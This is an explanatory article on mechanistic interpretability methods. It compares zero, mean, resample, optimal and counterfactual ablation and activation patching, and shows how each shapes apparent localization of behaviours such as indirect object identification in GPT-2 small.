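# How ablation method and unit of analysis shape apparent localization in neural networks

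## What it means to locate a behaviour inside a network

Localization is the claim that a behaviour depends on a small, identifiable part of a neural network. Localizing behaviours is a basic goal of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer the algorithms that networks learn from data. The evidence usually comes from ablation. Researchers run the network, replace the output of one part with a value that carries no information about the input, and measure how far performance falls. A large fall suggests that the part is responsible for the behaviour, and no change suggests that it is irrelevant, but either conclusion can be wrong. The size of the fall depends on the replacement value and on what the researcher counts as one part, so the same behaviour in the same network can look confined to a few places or spread over many.

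### Inside a transformer

Most of these experiments are on transformers, the architecture shared by GPT, Gemini and Claude models, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A transformer language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It first looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, which has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

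A transformer keeps one running vector for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it.

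Each layer has an attention block, which contains several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). In symbols, leaving out a normalization step that rescales the vector before each reading:

stream after the layer = stream before + sum of the heads' outputs + MLP output

Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head compares the vector there with the vector at each position j up to and including i, and turns the scores into weights a(i, j) that add up to 1. Its output at i is the sum over j of a(i, j) · x(j) · W, where x(j) is the stream at position j and W is a learned matrix. If a head at the last token puts a weight of 0.9 on "Mary", it writes mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "Mary" into the last position.

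The MLP block works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A neuron multiplies the stream by its own input weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function to get a single number n, and adds n times its own output vector to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for these numbers because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

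After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one raw score per vocabulary token, the logit, and the softmax function converts logits into probabilities. Because everything enters the residual stream by addition, Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the embedding. The term for a component (a head or an MLP block) doesn't fully measure its importance, because a head in layer 5 may contribute nothing useful to the final sum and still matter a great deal if a head in layer 9 uses its output. Ablation captures both a component's direct effect on the logits and its effect through later components, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

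### The running example

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) analysed how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Discarding the name that occurs twice and outputting the other is enough to get this right.

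Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out something like this rule and sorted them into seven types. The counts below include one Duplicate Token Head and two Induction Heads whose attention patterns they called fuzzy.

| Head type | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | At "and", write information about the preceding "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
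| Induction | 4 | Produce the same kind of signal from what the Previous Token Heads wrote at "and" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At "to", pass the signal on, so that the Name Movers avoid "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying when a researcher ablates the Name Movers |

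Evidence other than ablation also supports these roles. The Name Movers put an average attention of 0.59 on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues computed what each of these heads would output if it attended perfectly to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To isolate part of what the S-Inhibition Heads transmit, they replaced those heads' outputs with the outputs from prompts in which the first two names were swapped, and the model's average preference for the right name became a preference for the wrong one.

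Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them at once left the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads are the ones that matter when the MLP blocks keep working, and the behaviour also needs at least some of those blocks.

### Putting a number on importance

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, state the quantity that nearly all such studies compute. For a part A and a measure of performance P,

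Δ = P(model without A) − P(model)

where P is an average over a chosen set of prompts. A can be a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction, meaning a line in activation space along which the network may encode some quantity. Li and Janson use a loss for P, so damage makes Δ positive. With a measure on which higher is better, damage makes it negative. In either case Δ describes the part's importance on those prompts only, and it leaves open what "without A" means in practice.

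Four measures recur:

- Probability: the probability the model gives to the right answer. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object 49% on average.
- Logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Mary minus John. The average on IOI is 3.56. A difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, since the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference.
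- KL divergence: the sum, over all tokens t, of p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)), where p is the intact model's distribution and q the ablated model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows with any departure, helpful or harmful.
- Accuracy: the share of prompts on which the model gets the answer right, under some rule for what counts as right.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranks the indirect object above the subject on 99.3% of IOI prompts, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the task. The gap probably comes largely from the scoring rule, since it is easier for a name to rank above one other name than above every other token in the vocabulary.

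Different measures can give different results for the same ablation. Suppose the intact model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to Mary, 0.02 to John and 0.48 to all other tokens together, and that ablation changes these to 0.25, 0.01 and 0.74. The probability of the right answer has halved, and the KL divergence has risen from 0 to about 0.15. But the logit difference is unchanged, because Mary is still 25 times as probable as John, and so is an accuracy that compares only the two names. Whether the ablated part "matters for IOI" depends on whether the task includes working out that a name comes next.

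### What "localized" claims

A behaviour is localized, relative to a given unit of analysis, when a few parts account for most of Δ, and distributed when many parts each account for a little. For example, two networks could both reach a logit difference of 3.6, one with a single head supplying 3.2 of it and the other with 36 heads supplying 0.1 each. Ablating the most important head would remove most of the logit difference in the first network and very little in the second. Real networks fall somewhere between, so localization is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on which units are counted. The 26 IOI heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues, who counted pairs of a head and a token position, put the same circuit at 1.1% of the total.

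"Depends on" can also mean several things, which an experiment has to keep apart.

A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Replacing the head's output with its output on random words makes the completion fail, so the head is necessary.

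A part is sufficient if supplying it alone brings the behaviour back. If the toy model runs on random words and we insert the neuron's output from the "Nobel Peace" run, the model predicts "Prize" again. Inserting the head's output does not work, because the neuron also needs "Peace". The neuron's output already contains the results of everything upstream of it, so "sufficient" here does not mean that the neuron produced the behaviour by itself. Necessity and sufficiency also differ in real models. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads, which normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so the heads hardly matter by the test of necessity.

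A part is specific to a behaviour if disabling it harms that behaviour and leaves others mostly intact. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small is not specific to IOI. It is the only MLP block whose removal on its own damages IOI, but Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, point out that it strongly affects GPT-2's outputs whatever the task. An experiment that measured Δ only on IOI prompts would rank the block highly without revealing its effect on other tasks. Showing specificity also requires a small Δ on prompts from unrelated tasks.

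### Why people want it

Zhang and Nanda give the usual reasons for wanting this kind of understanding: finding and fixing a model's errors, steering its outputs, and explaining behaviours that emerge in training. Someone who wants to correct one false fact or remove one dangerous capability would like to change a few weights and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A large Δ is not enough to make this possible. The part must also be specific to the behaviour, or the edit will do damage elsewhere, and the rest of the network must be unable to compensate, or the behaviour will survive.

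A located mechanism can also suggest where a model will fail. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the subject by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then wrongly preferred John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

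### The choices in every experiment

To compute Δ, a researcher has to make several choices that the formula does not specify. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) catalogue them in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The table lists the main ones, with the settings that Wang and colleagues used to test their whole circuit, which kept 87% of the logit difference.

| Choice | Common options | IOI circuit test |
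|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Layer, head, MLP block, neuron, direction, learned feature | Head |
| Replacement value | Zeros, an average, the value from another prompt, random noise | Average over prompts with three unrelated names |
| Direction of the patch | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Token positions | All, or only some | Specific positions for each head |
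| Target of the ablation | The part, or everything except the part | Everything except the circuit |
| Metric | Probability, logit difference, KL divergence, accuracy | Logit difference |

A clean run uses a prompt that elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted run uses a matched prompt with different key information, such as other names. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run, and denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run. In the Nobel example, noising showed that the head was necessary and denoising showed that the neuron was sufficient. Noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency when the target is the part itself. Noising everything except the part also tests sufficiency, because it tests whether the part can produce the behaviour while the rest of the network works from the wrong prompt. A report that mentions only "ablation" therefore doesn't make clear which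 property the experiment tested.

Miller and colleagues add another choice, which is whether the replacement reaches every later component that receives the part's output or only one of them. They compared seven well-known studies, including the IOI work, and found that no two used the same settings. If a head matters in one of these studies but not in another, the difference in settings may be the reason.

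## Replacing a component with a constant: zero, mean and optimal ablation

The simplest way to ablate a component is to give it the same output on every prompt. Researchers choose among three constants: zero, the component's average output, and the value that harms the model least. To compare them, let A(x) be the component's output on prompt x, M(x) the intact model's output, and M(x; a) the model's output on x when a researcher fixes the component's output at a. Li and Janson measure how far predictions move from the intact model's own predictions, not from the right answers. The intact model then has a loss of zero, so the component's importance is simply

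Δ = average over x of loss(M(x; a), M(x))

and the methods differ only in a:

- Zero ablation: a = 0
- Mean ablation: a = the average of A(x') over a reference set of prompts x'
- Optimal ablation: a = a*, the constant that makes Δ as small as possible

Resample ablation is the natural comparison because it also replaces the component's output with a value unrelated to x. It sets a = A(x') for a random prompt x', so a changes from run to run.

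Since components add their outputs to the residual stream, zero ablation removes one term from a sum, and mean ablation replaces the term with a fixed vector. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this fact to shrink models by deleting zero-ablated heads and replacing each mean-ablated head with one constant vector. Optimal ablation also leaves a constant vector, but its value has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce Δ.

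Mean ablation takes some care when prompts vary in length, as IOI prompts do. Li and Janson compute a separate constant for each token position. If only one prompt is long enough to reach a position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, which identifies the prompt. They avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Worked examples

Suppose a component outputs 10 + x, where x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the rest of the model subtracts 10. The intact model returns x. With squared error as the loss, the four methods give:

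| Method | Component's output | Model returns | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | (11² + 9²)/2 = 101 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | −1 or +1, regardless of x | (0² + 2²)/2 = 2 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | (1² + 1²)/2 = 1 |
| Optimal | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The optimal constant is 10 because replacing the output with a constant a gives a loss of (a − 10)² + 1. More generally, if the rest of the model only shifts the component's output, and that output has mean μ and variance σ², then the loss is μ² + σ² under zero ablation, 2σ² under resampling, and σ² under mean or optimal ablation. The σ² term comes from the output's dependence on x. The μ² term comes from removing an offset that the rest of the model relies on, and here it accounts for 100 of zero ablation's loss of 101.

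An offset like this can change which component looks important. Suppose the model has a second component that outputs 3y, where y is also +1 or −1 at random, and the model returns x + 3y. Zero-ablating the components one at a time gives gaps of 101 and 9, so the component with the offset accounts for 92% of their sum. Mean ablation gives gaps of 1 and 9, and its share falls to 10%.

Mean ablation can also be misleading. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often and the model returns the square of that output, so the intact model always returns 1. The sign makes no difference, so a good measure of the component's importance should be 0. Resampling gives 0 because the square of either value is 1. Optimal ablation also gives 0, with a* equal to 1 or −1. But the component's average output is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation both make the model return 0 and give an importance of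 1.

The trouble is that an average need not resemble any of the values that went into it. Consider a component whose output is a point on a circle of radius 1, with every angle equally likely. The mean is the centre of the circle, at a distance of 1 from every output that the component ever gives. The harm this does depends on how the rest of the model uses the point:

- If the model returns both coordinates, a constant at distance r from the centre costs r² + 1. The centre is the best choice at 1, and any point on the circle costs 2.
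- If the model returns the squared distance from the centre, the intact answer is always 1. The centre costs 1 and any point on the circle costs 0.
- If the model returns all three numbers, the cost is r² + 1 + (r² − 1)². The centre and the circle both cost 2, and the minimum is 1.75, at a distance of about 0.71 from the centre.

In the last case, even the optimal constant is a value the component never outputs. Li and Janson state that the mean is the best constant when the loss is squared error and the later computation is linear in the component's output. Most transformer components feed into later attention and MLP blocks, which are nonlinear, and Li and Janson warn that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor replacement in strongly nonlinear models.

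### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input x that later parts of the model would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the model treat x as a different input x' or can conflict with the information other components carry about x. Such a conflict may put the model in a state that no training input produced.

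They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two inputs, x and x', and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. The classifier gives x the probabilities (1, 0) and x' the probabilities (0, 1). If the component's information were missing, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), which has a KL divergence of log 2 (about 0.69) from the original output. If a researcher instead runs the classifier on x and inserts the component's value from x', the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. With the less extreme probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the divergence is about 0.64 for the even split and 4.5 for the inserted value. Both interventions delete the same information, so the difference comes from spoofing. The value from x' is an ordinary activation, so spoofing doesn't require unusual ones.

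Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all use a replacement that is statistically independent of x. Li and Janson call any such method a total ablation, because nothing of the component's information about x survives. They then prove that optimal ablation gives the smallest Δ of any total ablation. The proof is short:

1. For each fixed value a, let g(a) be the average loss over all prompts when the component outputs a.
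2. A total ablation draws its replacement from some distribution that doesn't depend on x. Its Δ is therefore the average of g(a) over that distribution. (Zero and mean ablation always draw the same value.)
3. An average of g(a) cannot be lower than the smallest value of g, which is g(a*). So Δ for the optimal constant is at most Δ for the other method.

In the example with the offset of 10, g(a) = (a − 10)² + 1. Resampling draws 9 or 11, and g(9) = g(11) = 2. Zero ablation gives g(0) = 101, and the minimum is g(10) = 1.

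Step 2 requires the replacement value to be independent of x. This condition fails when a method adds random noise to A(x), because the noisy value still depends on x, and in counterfactual ablation (also called noising), because the matched prompt shares most of its words with x. Either method can in principle do less damage than the best constant. The guarantee also applies only to the loss and prompts used in the minimisation, so a constant that minimises KL divergence need not be the one that best preserves the logit difference.

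Li and Janson conclude from the proof that when another total ablation gives a larger Δ than optimal ablation, the excess is due entirely to spoofing, since the optimal constant achieves a lower Δ without conveying any information about x. The optimal Δ can still include some spoofing, because a component that always carries strong and exact information may have no neutral value.

### How large the differences are in GPT-2 small

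Li and Janson measured Δ for all 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI, with KL divergence as the loss. They compared the results with those of counterfactual ablation, using the same prompt with its names replaced by different random ones. They also tried a variant of mean ablation that averages over these changed prompts.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
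|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Δ | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal Δ as a share of this Δ, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, the gap under zero ablation is nine times as large as under optimal ablation. It is nearly six times as large under resampling and three times as large under mean ablation. Li and Janson's argument implies that most of the gap these methods measure for a typical component comes from spoofing.

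The rank correlations matter more for localization because they show how far two methods agree on the order of the 156 components. The correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation is 0.590, so their shortlists of important heads could differ considerably. Optimal ablation agrees best with the counterfactual order. How much this counts in its favour depends on how good a standard counterfactual ablation is. Counterfactual ablation needs a person to decide which words to change for each task, but Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier methods at isolating deletion, since the matched prompt keeps most of the surrounding information consistent.

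The median gaps under optimal and counterfactual ablation are nearly equal, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. This suggests that a minority of components have large counterfactual gaps, and that replacing them with a well-chosen constant does much less damage.

The ablation method also affects how small a circuit (a set of components and connections claimed to carry out a behaviour) can be. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits under each method. When they kept 1,000 connections for IOI, optimal ablation of the rest gave a KL divergence 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. By this measure, a circuit of the same size accounts for much more of the behaviour under optimal ablation.

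Circuits that people had already found by hand also look better under optimal ablation. The best IOI circuit of the same size as the manual one had a Δ only 29% lower, whereas under the other methods the search found circuits with fewer connections and a Δ 84 to 85% lower. The pattern was similar on a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a date range with a later year. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the older methods penalise the manual circuits for spoofing by the parts outside them. The results fit that explanation, which assumes that the manual circuits are nearly complete.

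A fitted constant can sharpen localization in studies of factual recall. In causal tracing, a researcher hides the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores the original output of a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Researchers usually hide the subject by adding random noise to its embeddings. Li and Janson compared this with replacing the embeddings with a fitted constant in GPT-2 XL, restoring five consecutive attention layers at a time at the last token.

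| Layers restored | Random noise | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best window | 20.2% recovered | 42.6% recovered (layers 30–34) |
| Windows centred on layers 15–23, average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

Most layers seem to contribute a little with noise, whereas with the constant a few contribute a lot and most contribute almost nothing. Li and Janson fitted the constant to maximise the probability recovered by restoring the layers, which should raise the recovery figures. That could explain part of the peak at layers 30–34 but not the lower figures in the middle layers. They fitted it on 60% of the prompts and measured on the other 40%, so the peak doesn't come from memorising particular prompts. The constant also hides the subject more thoroughly, since the probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7% with the constant and to 12.3% with noise.

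### Zero ablation can make a behaviour look spread out

García-Carrasco and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation by cutting GPT-2 small down to the parts that a task needs. One of their tasks was to predict the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". Starting at the last layer and working backwards, they ablate one component at a time and measure how much the KL divergence from the original model rises. If the rise is below a fixed threshold, they remove the component permanently and run the next test on the smaller model.

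At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger model than mean ablation. It could remove up to about 20% of the parameters, not counting the embedding and output matrices, before accuracy fell to zero. Repeated runs at a single threshold also gave models of different sizes and accuracies. Mean ablation produced a model 33% smaller that kept all the MLP blocks but only two attention heads, and it got every validation prompt right. When the procedure could also remove MLP blocks, it produced a model 66% smaller, with three heads, six MLP blocks and 83.6% accuracy.

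García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the difference to later components, which are more likely to receive unfamiliar input when an earlier head outputs zero. This increases the measured drop in performance from removing a head, so more heads pass the threshold. Acronym prediction therefore appears to need many more heads under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

Mean ablation has the opposite bias. The constant vector that replaces a head's output still includes whatever the head contributes on every prompt in the reference set. García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned heads with mean ablation and obtained an IOI model with 100% accuracy, but it kept only 57% of the heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified by hand. One explanation they give is that a head can matter under one kind of ablation and still be well approximated by its average output. Such a head makes the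 same contribution to the behaviour each time, so whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether the task includes that fixed contribution.

### Zero ablation can make a behaviour look concentrated

In May 2026 an independent researcher reported a case of the opposite error in a study of induction, the ability to continue "A B ... A" with "B", in Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few of its many features (here about 16,000). One feature was much more active on 2,000 induction sequences than on matched controls, and it appeared to respond to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase.

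To find which attention head drives this feature, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and recorded the change in the feature's activation.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation pointed clearly to head 3, and the researcher had half-drafted a write-up of a circuit with one head and one feature before trying mean ablation. With mean ablation, the feature's activation did not drop for any head.

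Head 3 behaves like the component that outputs 10 + x. If it adds roughly the same amount to the feature on every sequence, setting it to zero removes that amount, and setting it to its mean keeps it. Head 3 could still matter for induction, because the researcher averaged over induction sequences, which all contain a repeated token. If head 3 signals repetition on every one of them, the average includes some of that signal. Averaging over control sequences without repetition would help distinguish this signal from an offset unrelated to repetition.

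The two methods agreed on another feature, which seemed to respond to tokens in parallel or repeated phrasing. It fell by about 30% under both methods when the researcher ablated head 6.

The researcher notes that the result covers only one model, one layer and one size of autoencoder. The qualitative finding held for autoencoders from three training seeds, but the effect sizes came from a single run. All the prompts were synthetic, and the study did not test resampling. The mean-ablation result could arise because many heads each contribute a little, or because several heads are each enough to activate the feature, so that losing any one of them makes no difference.

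In a second experiment, the researcher removed features instead of heads, taking out more and more of those most associated with induction, and measured how far accuracy on the copying task fell from a baseline of about 58%.

| Features ablated | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Fall per added feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

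Ablating 50 random features caused a loss of less than one point, so the effect is specific to the selected features. But the top five account for only about a quarter of the loss from the top 50, and ablating the most important single head caused a loss of 6.6 points, more than ablating the top ten features together. The researcher recommends publishing the whole curve, because saying that "ablating 50 features breaks the task" would suggest more concentration than the curve supports. The height of the curve is also uncertain, since the loss from 50 features was 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 points for the three autoencoders.

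The acronym and Gemma results are compatible because zero ablation exaggerates the importance of any component with a large average output that the rest of the model relies on. The behaviour looks confined to one component if only that component has such an output, but spread over all the components compared if most of them do, as may be the case for the heads of GPT-2 small.

### Where the choice matters less

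Some comparisons of ablation methods find only small differences. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, studied a ResNet-18 image classifier with 2,306 convolutional filters, each responding to a particular local pattern in the image. They ablated random sets of filters, recorded how the classifier's confidence in the right label changed, and used linear regression to give each filter a score for each image.

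They did this once by setting the filters to zero and once by halving their activations. The two sets of scores were very similar, and the scores from halving also predicted the effects of setting the filters to zero. Both interventions push activations towards zero, so their agreement is less surprising than agreement between zero and mean ablation would have been. Shah and colleagues note that setting a component to zero systematically shifts activations away from their usual values rather than removing the component.

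In the appendix to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues ran a closer test, comparing zero, mean and resample ablation on all 16 heads of a small transformer at many points during its training. The three methods gave curves of mostly the same shape. The main exception was one head in the second layer, which showed a temporary peak in importance only under zero ablation. Resampling separated the different kinds of heads most clearly, but they judged the practical differences small enough to use mean ablation by default. Their network had two layers and no MLP blocks, so there was little later computation for an unusual value to disturb. They also measured the loss on general text, not on a narrow task. In a 12-layer model on IOI, a bad replacement value can disturb much more of the later computation.

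Zero would be a fair replacement if the network had learned to treat it as a sign that a component is missing. Dropout, a training method that sets random parts of a network to zero, can teach this. Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages a network to spread each computation over several components, because it must work without any given one. Zero-ablation scores for such a network would be more accurate, but its behaviours would be harder to localize.

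### Whether a fitted constant flatters the ablated model

One objection to optimal ablation is that it searches for the constant that makes the ablated model perform best. Li and Janson acknowledge that this may cause the model to use mechanisms it did not previously use for the task, especially if several paths through the network lead to the same answer.

Zero and optimal ablation can both give Δ = 0 for a component that the model uses on every input. Suppose x is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and two components each output x. The rest of the model returns the first component's output if it is positive and the second's otherwise, so the intact model always uses the first. Under squared error, replacing the first component's output with its mean, 2, gives Δ = 1, and resampling it gives Δ = 2. Replacing it with zero or any negative constant makes the model return the second component's output,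 which is always correct, so zero and optimal ablation both give Δ = 0.

An importance of 0 is correct under Li and Janson's definition, which measures importance by the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. This model could still have performed perfectly without it. Finding which component the intact model actually uses would require a different measure.

Li and Janson reply that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because redundancy wastes capacity. The Backup Name Mover Heads of GPT-2 small are some evidence against this on the task they study. The objection is more serious for circuits than for single heads. When a researcher ablates hundreds of connections and fits the constants while choosing the circuit, the constants can adapt to one another as well as to the task. They can carry information that is true of every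 prompt, such as that the next word is a name, though not information about a particular prompt. A low Δ then shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour with those constants, but not that the intact model produces it that way.

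## Replacing a component with its value on another input

A component's output can depend on many features of a text, such as its language, topic, grammar and the names in it. Replacing the output with a constant removes its response to all of them. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the output with its value on a second prompt, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. This tests which components respond to that difference.

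### Three runs of the model

Zhang and Nanda describe the procedure as three runs. For example, the model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Clean run: run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store the outputs of the components under study.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record its predictions.
3. Patched run: run the model on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored value from the clean run. Later components then compute from the altered residual stream.

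Repeating the third run for every component gives a map of effects. The usual score is the normalized logit difference. If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", then

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose LD is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the lost preference for "Paris". A score of 0 means the patch left LD unchanged, and 1 means full recovery. A patch that pushes the model further towards "Rome" scores below 0.

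Heimersheim and Nanda treat resample ablation as another name for patching corrupted values into a clean run. In practice, the two methods differ in how much the two prompts have in common. A random IOI prompt may differ from the original in its objects and wording as well as its names, which fits Li and Janson's finding that substituting values from a random prompt did nearly twice as much damage on average as substituting values from a matched one.

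Patching position by position requires prompts with the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from damaged input, therefore patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, since deleting words or inserting distracting ones shifts every later position. Even then, it excludes pairs that the tokenizer splits into different numbers of tokens.

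### What a patch changes and what it leaves alone

A patch can have an effect only if the component's output differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian locates the parts that represent the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. A researcher can contrast "in the city of" with "in the country of" to find the parts that determine which attribute the model recalls.

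Patching a component with its value on another prompt preserves any information the two prompts share. For example, a component that detects that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, does the same thing on "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching it between these prompts has no effect, even if the model could not answer without it. A patching map therefore omits such components and can make the computation look more concentrated than it is.

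Two corruptions that change the answer in the same way can trace different information. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count letters, starting from the prompt "The number of a's in apple is". One corruption replaces "apple" with "ada", and the other replaces "a's" with "p's". Both change the answer from one to two, but the first traces information about the word and the second about which letter to count.

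IOI prompts offer more options. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of a sentence whose names are "John and Mary … John".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name repeats, and so the answer and its position | The value and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer, which stays in second place | The value of the indirect object, but not its position |
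| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, but not the pattern of repetition | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name repeats | What depends on there being a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names and the repetition | All the relevant components together |

They recommend small changes for exploring, because these show what each component tracks, and broad changes for confirming a finished hypothesis about a circuit.

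### Noising and denoising

The three-run procedure above is denoising. Noising instead inserts corrupted values into the clean run. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, and Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to explain why.

Let A and B be components that feed a third, C, which determines the output. In an AND gate, C gives the right answer only if both A and B have their clean values. In an OR gate, one clean value is enough. In a sum, each input contributes half. Patching A alone has these effects:

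| | Noising A (B stays clean) | Denoising A (B stays corrupted) |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | The answer is lost, so A looks important | Nothing changes, so A looks irrelevant |
| A OR B | Nothing changes, so A looks irrelevant | The answer returns, so A looks important |
| A + B | Half of the effect is lost | Half of the effect returns |

The results for B are the same by symmetry, and patching C has a full effect in either direction. A researcher who only denoises an AND gate, or only noises an OR gate, would therefore conclude that the behaviour is localized in C, even though the computation has three parts in both cases.

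AND gates arise when a component depends on several kinds of information, as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example does. OR gates arise when components are redundant, like the Name Mover Heads and their backups.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this to classify the connections between components. They searched for one circuit by noising and another of the same size by denoising, then labeled a connection AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appeared in both.

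They checked the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and clearly more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little. When they matched the components to the roles that Wang and colleagues had described, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role and the AND gates typically joined heads with different roles, as one would expect if OR gates reflect redundancy.

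The labels depend on the two circuits being comparable in size. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it will contain some additive connections that the smaller circuit lacks, and the method will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues keep the sizes equal, a choice that they found works acceptably but did not derive from the theory.

Noising is more common than denoising in circuit searches, but it tends to miss redundant parts. Chen and colleagues showed that deleting a circuit found by noising and denoising together damaged the model more than deleting a noising-only circuit with the same number of connections. Both kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well on their own, so that test alone would not have revealed the missing parts.

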